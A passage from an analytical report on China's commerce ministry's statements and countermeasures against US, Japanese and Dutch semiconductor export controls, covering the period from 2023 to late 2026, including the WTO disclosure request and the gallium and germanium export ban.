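The ministry gave no reason in these statements for treating the two governments differently. The most directly supported explanation is that it still hoped to obtain Dutch machines. It repeatedly asked the Dutch to respect contracts, and Wang did so in person within three months of ASML's disclosure. Because the Dutch government decides on each licence separately, persuasion could still get a machine delivered. But Japan also assesses exports case by case, and it sold China more chipmaking equipment than any other country in 2023, so the same reasoning should have led the ministry to treat Japan gently too.

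Japan's longer list may have caused more offence. On April 28, 2023, the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade complained that it contained many widely used civilian goods, including some that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export controls, had expressly left off its own list. The ministry mentioned objections from Chinese industry in its May statement. However, the ministry also called Japan's 2024 proposal a wrong practice and threatened a response, even though that proposal covered only four technologies.

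Political friction with Japan may explain why the ministry criticized Japan and the Netherlands differently, and it is consistent with both the 2023 and the 2024 statements, but the evidence is circumstantial. Wang raised the chip controls alongside complaints about the G7, which does not include the Netherlands, and about Japan's general view of China. The ministry said allies restricted exports because they were coerced, but this does not explain the difference, since in April 2023 it described Japan as coerced too.

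### A request for disclosure, not a lawsuit

At the WTO, China asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands the same questions. Media reported in January 2023 that the three had agreed to limit exports of chipmaking tools to China, but the governments had not published a text. ASML said that month that an agreement was not yet final but would cover advanced chipmaking technology "including but not limited to advanced lithography tools", according to Ip in *China seeks WTO review of chip export restrictions led by US*.

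China raised the matter on April 3 and 4, 2023, in the Council for Trade in Goods, where WTO members discuss one another's trade measures. Its representative asked whether the agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands existed and, if so, whether the three countries should notify other members and let them review it. *China strongly criticizes US over its use of national security measures* (Kanth, 2023) gives the fullest account. China argued that the three might be keeping the contents secret because the agreement broke WTO rules, and that it had reason to believe they had made it under American pressure. It asked them to notify the WTO of the agreement and any measures that followed, and asked the WTO to monitor those measures more closely.

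In the replies reported by Feng (2023) in *China Insists US, Japan, Netherlands Clarify if They Have Reached Chip Export*, none of the three governments confirmed or denied the agreement. The United States said only that the council was not the right place to discuss national security. Japan said it ran strict export controls under its own foreign exchange and trade law, consistent with WTO agreements. The European Union, answering for the Netherlands, said that EU rules let member states add national controls on security grounds and that a Dutch decree would follow before the summer.

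Reuters' *China urges WTO to sift US-led chip export curbs* (2023) and Feng describe China's request to the WTO as one for information and closer supervision only. The state-owned newspaper Global Times wrongly called it a lawsuit in *China lodges lawsuit at WTO against Japan over semiconductor export control measures* (2023). CGTN's *China urges Japan to rectify actions on semiconductor export curbs* (2023) attributed the claim of a lawsuit to the ministry's spokesperson, but China Daily's report of the same April 4 statement does not include it. A lawsuit would have needed a formal request for consultations, like the one China filed against the United States in December 2022. The trade press report *US and China clash over national security exception at Goods Council meeting*, from WTTL, lists the request as a new trade concern, one of 41 concerns heard at the meeting. The request did not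 require a panel ruling, or require the United States, Japan or the Netherlands to change their controls.

### Were the allies coerced?

Japan and the Netherlands both presented their controls as their own decisions. Nishimura said in March 2023 that Japan had no particular country in mind and was not following the American measures, which differed in content. He wanted to stop military use of advanced chips. The Dutch government similarly said in 2023 that chips made with the controlled equipment could contribute to advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. Dutch trade minister Reinette Klever justified the 2024 expansion of the controls by citing new security risks from technological advances and "the current geopolitical context" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024).

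As Japan claimed, the text of its rules singles out no country, but this is less true of their effect. According to the Chinese trade promotion council, exports to China need case-by-case approval, while exports to 42 countries and regions that Japan considers friendly do not. The council argued that this difference could break the WTO rule on equal treatment of members. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) notes that the rules followed talks with the United States and the Netherlands about further restricting exports to China. Nishimura said Japan considered the measure necessary "in light of the opinions exchanged" with allies and partners, and named both countries.

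There is good evidence of American pressure. Ip reported that Japan acted after months of US lobbying and that the Dutch government had also been under pressure to align with Washington. Bloomberg reported that ASML cancelled some shipments to China at US request, weeks before the Dutch export ban on those machines was due to take effect. In its January 2024 announcement, ASML did not say why the Dutch government revoked the licence, but it mentioned recent discussions with American officials about the reach of the US rules.

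Washington could also restrict some of ASML's sales without Dutch consent. The October 2023 US rules covered certain DUV immersion machines bound for a limited number of advanced factories. This power gave the Dutch government a reason to cooperate, since the alternative was to let Washington decide on Dutch exports. China had already complained about the foreign direct product rule at the April 2023 WTO meeting, where its delegate compared the rule to the United States forbidding a Chinese edition of a European's story because the author had written it on an American computer.

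The Dutch expansion of September 2024 shows both American influence and Dutch resistance to it. The US Commerce Department updated its own rules the day before the Dutch announcement, and the Dutch text adopted American wording on lithography, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site Huanqiu. But the United States already controlled some sales of ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines. ASML said exporters would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one. It called the change technical and expected no effect on its finances. Van Gerven (2024), in *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*, also described the Netherlands as taking over decisions on all of ASML's immersion machines, which it had previously shared with Washington. The ministry presented the expansion as another case of the United States coercing a country to tighten its controls, and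 did not mention this transfer of authority.

The evidence supports the ministry's claim that Washington pressed its allies, but "coercion" implies that they acted against their own judgement. The reports describe lobbying and overlapping US rules, not a specific threat to either government. If Japan's list went far beyond what other countries had proposed, as China's trade promotion council complained, Japan was doing more than following US orders, which also weakens the claim of coercion.

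The ministry has defended its own export controls much as Japan and the Netherlands defended theirs. Two days after its July 2023 statement on the Dutch rules, it announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. Shu denied that these controls targeted any country and said that "export control does not prohibit exports", according to MOFCOM.

### The same pattern after 2024

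The ministry again took a harsher tone with Japan than with the Netherlands in 2025. When the Netherlands announced further controls that January, the ministry expressed "serious concerns" and again asked the Dutch to respect contracts, but made no threat (Global Times, *China expresses serious concerns about Dutch government's chip-related export controls*, 2025). On April 3, Japan announced controls on more than ten further items, including some chip-testing equipment and photomasks, the plates that carry circuit patterns (Bloomberg Government, *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls*, 2025). The ministry told Japan to "correct its wrongdoings" and promised "necessary measures" (Xinhua, *China voices opposition to Japan's semiconductor export controls*, 2025).

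In January 2026 the ministry tightened controls on exports of dual-use items to Japan, but it attributed the decision to a Japanese leader's remarks about possible armed intervention in the Taiwan Strait, not to chip controls (MOFCOM, 2026).

By then some American legislators wanted to write the alignment of allies' controls into law. On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to do so, the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), along with other export control bills. The ministry responded three days later in its *Remarks on U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee's Passage of the MATCH Act*, which did not name Japan or the Netherlands. It warned that such laws would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order", and said it would follow the bills' progress, assess their effect on China and "decisively take necessary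 measures".

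## December 2024: a statement followed by an export ban

On November 28, 2024, He Yadong warned that China would take "necessary measures" if Washington escalated its controls. The US had not issued a new rule at that point. According to MOFCOM's transcript, he was responding to a question about an email in which the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told its members to expect new restrictions as soon as that week.

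Washington filed its main rule at 8:45 a.m. on December 2, which was 9:45 p.m. in Beijing. Global Times published the ministry's response at 11:42 p.m. in *US talks one way and acts another* (2024). The ministry dropped its earlier "if" and said China "will take necessary measures". It had also promised measures in October 2023, but this time it issued an order the next day.

In its statement, the ministry objected to tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, "storage chips" (memory chips, which here must mean HBM) and other items; the addition of 136 Chinese organisations to the Entity List; and the expansion of long-arm jurisdiction, which it said interfered in trade between China and third countries. It called these measures economic coercion and, in Xinhua's translation, a "non-market practice", a term Western governments normally use for Chinese subsidies.

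The ministry's figure of 136 is correct, but it covers only entities in China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced 140 additions. *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (BIS, 2024) places one of the other four companies in Japan, one in Singapore and two in South Korea.

BIS gave different reasons for listing different groups. It accused the largest group of helping to develop or produce chips for military use. It said ten others posed a significant risk of helping Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, support Beijing's goal of making advanced chips at home. It listed two investment firms and the manufacturer Wingtech for helping Beijing try to buy foreign companies with sensitive chipmaking skills and move them to China. BIS linked the foreign companies to the defence industries of the US and its allies, but this reason is closer to industrial policy than the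 accusation about military chips.

### What "third countries" meant

The complaint about third countries concerns the foreign direct product rule, which Washington uses to control some goods made abroad. The December package added two versions of the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), they cover certain chipmaking tools that foreign companies make with American technology, and tools containing parts, such as chips, that no one could make without that technology.

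One version applies by destination, covering sales to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, a group of 23 that includes China, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The other applies by customer, to organisations that BIS marked with a special footnote on the Entity List. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts 16 of them. BIS added nine that day and changed the entries of seven already on the list.

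Both versions exempt tools shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and other allies, most of them European, but not tools shipped from South Korea, Singapore or Malaysia. A Dutch company selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory therefore deals with its own government, while a Singaporean company selling a similar machine may need a US licence.

The ministry described the mechanism fairly, since the United States did claim authority over sales between a company in Singapore and a customer in China. The exemptions also gave other governments a reason to adopt their own controls, because the United States might then exempt their exporters. This is stronger evidence for the ministry's older complaint about pressure on allies than most of the evidence from 2023.

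BIS defended the wider reach on security grounds. It argued that Beijing wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry to build a world-class military, and that Chinese state media had called chips the "main battlefield" of military-civil fusion. If that is right, it makes little difference to American security whether a chipmaking tool comes from California or Singapore. BIS also said it had designed its controls to avoid significant effects on commercial supply chains, which the ministry disputed.

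### Announcement No. 46

On December 3 the ministry published a two-clause order. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it in full as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), and Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department reproduces the Chinese text.

| Part of the order | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Bans exports of dual-use items to US military users or for military uses | In force |
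| Clause 2, on four materials | Refuses licences "in principle" for dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Clause 2, on graphite | Requires stricter checks on who will use graphite items in the US, and for what | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Closing paragraph | Makes anyone, in any country, legally liable for passing Chinese-made items to the US in breach of the clauses | In force, but for now only clause 1 can be breached |

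The first clause lists no specific goods, so it covers everything China classes as dual-use. CGTN (2024) gave the official definition, which includes goods, technologies and services, and extends to anything that contributes to "an increase in military potential". The second clause applies to the listed goods whoever the user is, so an American maker of solar panels or mobile phone chips would lose its Chinese gallium just as an arms manufacturer would. The words "in principle" (原则上) still allow the ministry to grant a licence, so "ban" is a slight simplification.

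The order's closing paragraph extends it beyond China's borders. CISTEC (2024), a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, pointed out that the order also covers Chinese-made goods sent to the United States from a third country. A Japanese trader who buys Chinese germanium and sells it to a customer in Texas could break Chinese law without exporting anything from China.

The ministry had obtained some of the powers it needed only two days earlier, when the regulation on dual-use items took effect. Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024) lists the factors the ministry may consider when it assesses the risk of a destination country. The first two are the effect on China's security and interests, and China's non-proliferation obligations. Announcement No. 46 gives only these two reasons, and the ministry did not say what the United States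 had done with Chinese gallium to become a proliferation risk.

A ministry spokesperson was more direct the same day, accusing Washington of having "politicized and weaponized" trade and technology issues and of restricting exports to China without justification, according to *China strengthen export controls on relevant dual use items*. These accusations are reasons for retaliating and have little to do with non-proliferation.

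### From licences to a ban

In July 2023, ministry spokesperson Shu Jueting had said that China's new export licence requirements for gallium and germanium did not target any country. Bloomberg asked her whether exports of the two metals would fall as rare earth exports had when China began requiring licences for them, according to MOFCOM's transcript. Shu replied that applications that met the requirements would be approved. She also said that China had told the United States and the European Union in advance, through their regular export control talks.

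In August 2024 the ministry announced licensing rules for antimony, which manufacturers use in products from batteries to weapons, according to the Associated Press report *China bans exports to U.S. of key high-tech materials* (Kurtenbach, 2024). The antimony rules took effect on September 15. The August rules also covered equipment and technology related to superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, which go into cutting tools and protective coatings.

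A government can use a licence system against a country later even if the system targets no country when it starts. Exporters must name the buyer and the use, so officials can refuse one country's buyers without creating a new system. Shu's statement may well have been accurate in 2023, but seventeen months later the ministry used the same licences against the United States alone.

The ban mattered because there were few other suppliers. China is the largest source of both gallium and germanium, and the United States bought about half its supply of each directly from China, according to US Geological Survey figures that Kurtenbach cites. Some of the other half may have been Chinese metal that reached American buyers through other countries, a route that the closing paragraph of the order was aimed at. The market is small, with China exporting only about 23 tonnes of gallium in total in 2022.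 A country that bans exports in such a small market loses little revenue, while buyers may need years to build new refining capacity.

### "No longer safe and reliable"

Four Chinese industry associations also responded on December 3, encouraging Chinese companies to reconsider buying American chips and look for other suppliers, according to CSET's *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024). The China Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that US chips were "no longer safe and reliable" and that Chinese industries would have to be cautious about buying them. The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers condemned the "malicious blockade and suppression of China".

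The semiconductor association argued on commercial grounds that Washington's "arbitrary" controls disrupted American companies' supply chains and raised their costs, so Chinese customers could no longer count on deliveries. It did not allege hidden flaws or spying. Unreliable delivery is a serious concern for a carmaker that designs a model around one American chip. The association also asked the Chinese government to support reliable suppliers, which would benefit its own members. However, it was careless in saying that the US had listed "over 140 Chinese enterprises".

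The four trade groups' appeals had no legal force, but they probably reflected more than the groups' own opinions. CSET notes that the Communist Party controls all industry associations in China, and interprets the coordinated statements as a sign of what concerned the leadership. If that is right, Beijing could discourage purchases from companies such as Nvidia and Intel without issuing an order that Washington could challenge.

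On December 5 a Reuters reporter asked He Yadong what the ministry thought of American chips and how anyone could determine whether they were secure. He answered neither question. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce holds Regular Press Conference (December 5, 2024)* (2024) records him repeating the charges of overstretching national security, abuse of export controls and bullying, and again promising necessary measures. In the English transcript he dates the US package to December 12, but the correct date is December 2.

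Eleven weeks after the licensing requirement took effect, Reuters also asked how many companies had applied to export antimony and whether the ministry had issued any licences. He said there had been many applications, which officials were reviewing, but he mentioned no approvals.

### The charge of a double standard

At the same press conference, the South China Morning Post asked about the US State Department's reaction. The department had condemned China's new restrictions, promised "necessary steps" against further "coercive" measures, and said the ban showed why countries should diversify their supply chains away from China. On January 13, 2025, the US government launched an initiative to secure critical minerals, according to Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade measures.

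The ministry's spokesman replied that the United States was the one using coercion. He called China's order a reasonable way to protect its "security and development interests" and meet its international obligations. Citing development alongside security weakens the ministry's case, because its main complaint about Washington was that the Americans stretched the concept of security to cover economic interests.

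The ministry made the comparison more fully in October 2025. It had announced new controls on rare earths, metals with important military uses, and the United States had responded by planning a 100% tariff and controls on "all critical software". The ministry called this response a textbook "double standard". It said the US control list covers more than 3,000 items and China's only about 900, and that Washington applies a "de minimis" rule with a threshold as low as 0%. Under this rule, a foreign-made product falls under US control once its American content exceeds a set share, so at 0% any American content is enough.

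The number of items on a control list is a poor measure of its effect. One entry may cover a single chemical or a whole class of processors, and a short list can do great damage if other countries have nowhere else to buy, as with gallium. The point about the threshold is much stronger, because the December 2024 US package did set it at "any amount" of American chips in certain tools. Announcement No. 46 also binds foreigners, but only when they handle goods made in China. It does not cover a machine made in Malaysia just because it contains a Chinese part, although Article 49 of the 2024 regulation would allow the ministry to write such a rule.

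The mineral clause seems to have had motives beyond the non-proliferation grounds the ministry cited. The ministry imposed the ban a day after the US package and later suspended it during a trade truce. Suspending it for a trade deal would be odd if non-proliferation had required it. By contrast, the first clause, which bans supplying the US military, is an ordinary security control, and the ministry has kept it in force throughout.

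The American side of the comparison also has problems. BIS complained in the December 2024 rule that China's chip policy was a "detriment to the technology leadership of the United States and its allies", which is a commercial grievance as well as a military one. The State Department objected to a country using its control over a supply, but the US package relied on the same kind of control over chipmaking technology.

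But the two governments used their positions differently. Washington mainly wanted to keep China from making advanced chips, and China could do little to have those controls lifted short of giving up on making them. The mineral clause was something Beijing could offer to withdraw. If "coercive" is taken narrowly to mean pressure meant to win a concession, it fits that clause better than it fits the US controls on China. The word also fits the exemptions Washington offered its allies.

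### A suspended ban and new threats

The ministry used its new powers again on January 2, 2025, when it banned exports of dual-use items to 28 US organisations, including the arms manufacturer General Dynamics, according to Global Times' *China adds 28 US entities to dual-use export control list* (2025).

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. The ministry replied that any organisation or individual that carried out the US measures, or helped to, might break Chinese law and face legal liability, according to the Xinhua text in RTHK's *US ban on use of Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying'* (2025). Its statements of 2022 and 2023 had not included this threat. Earlier warnings had been aimed at governments, but this one was aimed at companies,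 and a cloud provider in a third country could have to choose between breaking American rules and breaking Chinese ones.

The anti-discrimination investigation into US chip measures followed in September. MOFCOM based it on three articles of China's Foreign Trade Law, invited affected companies to take part, and said that "corresponding measures" would depend on the circumstances. Because the ministry both brought the investigation and decides its outcome, rather than leaving the decision to outsiders as in China's WTO case against the US controls, it can reach a finding whenever one is useful.

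On November 9, 2025, MOFCOM's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) suspended the second clause of Announcement No. 46 until November 27, 2026. The suspension let Chinese exporters sell to the United States again, but they still needed the licences introduced in 2023 and 2024.

The ministry's language about chips was also milder for a time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in its chip rules. The Chinese ministry's spokesperson, He Yongqian, urged Washington to correct its wrong practices and stop discriminating against China, but Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) reports no threat of measures. When Xi Jinping visited the White House that September, the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months and left technology restrictions and rare earth supplies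 for later talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

China renewed its threats on November 17, 2026, a day after the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Controls on shipments to China do not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres. The new rule requires US licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The foreign ministry again commented first. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction, and promised "necessary measures".

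The commerce ministry's statement came that evening and went further. It said China would "take countermeasures" if Washington insisted on going its own way, according to Global Times' English report, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Chinese text, published by National Business Daily (2026), uses 反制措施 ("countermeasures") where the ministry usually writes 必要措施 ("necessary measures"). The stronger term openly describes the response as retaliation. But the threat was conditional, like the one of November 28, 2024, and the ministry also asked Washington to return to consultation.

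Two days later Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. Both spoke warmly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). On November 24, a week after threatening countermeasures, the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral clause from November 28 to January 27, 2027, as Xinhua reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). The two months match the extension of the truce. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, called the decision a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ministry also keeps the ban available, since the mineral clause takes effect again on January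 28 unless the ministry acts.

On December 3, 2026, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's appearance at a congressional hearing in Washington. Mao said she did not know the details, but that China's position on US chip controls was consistent, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet.
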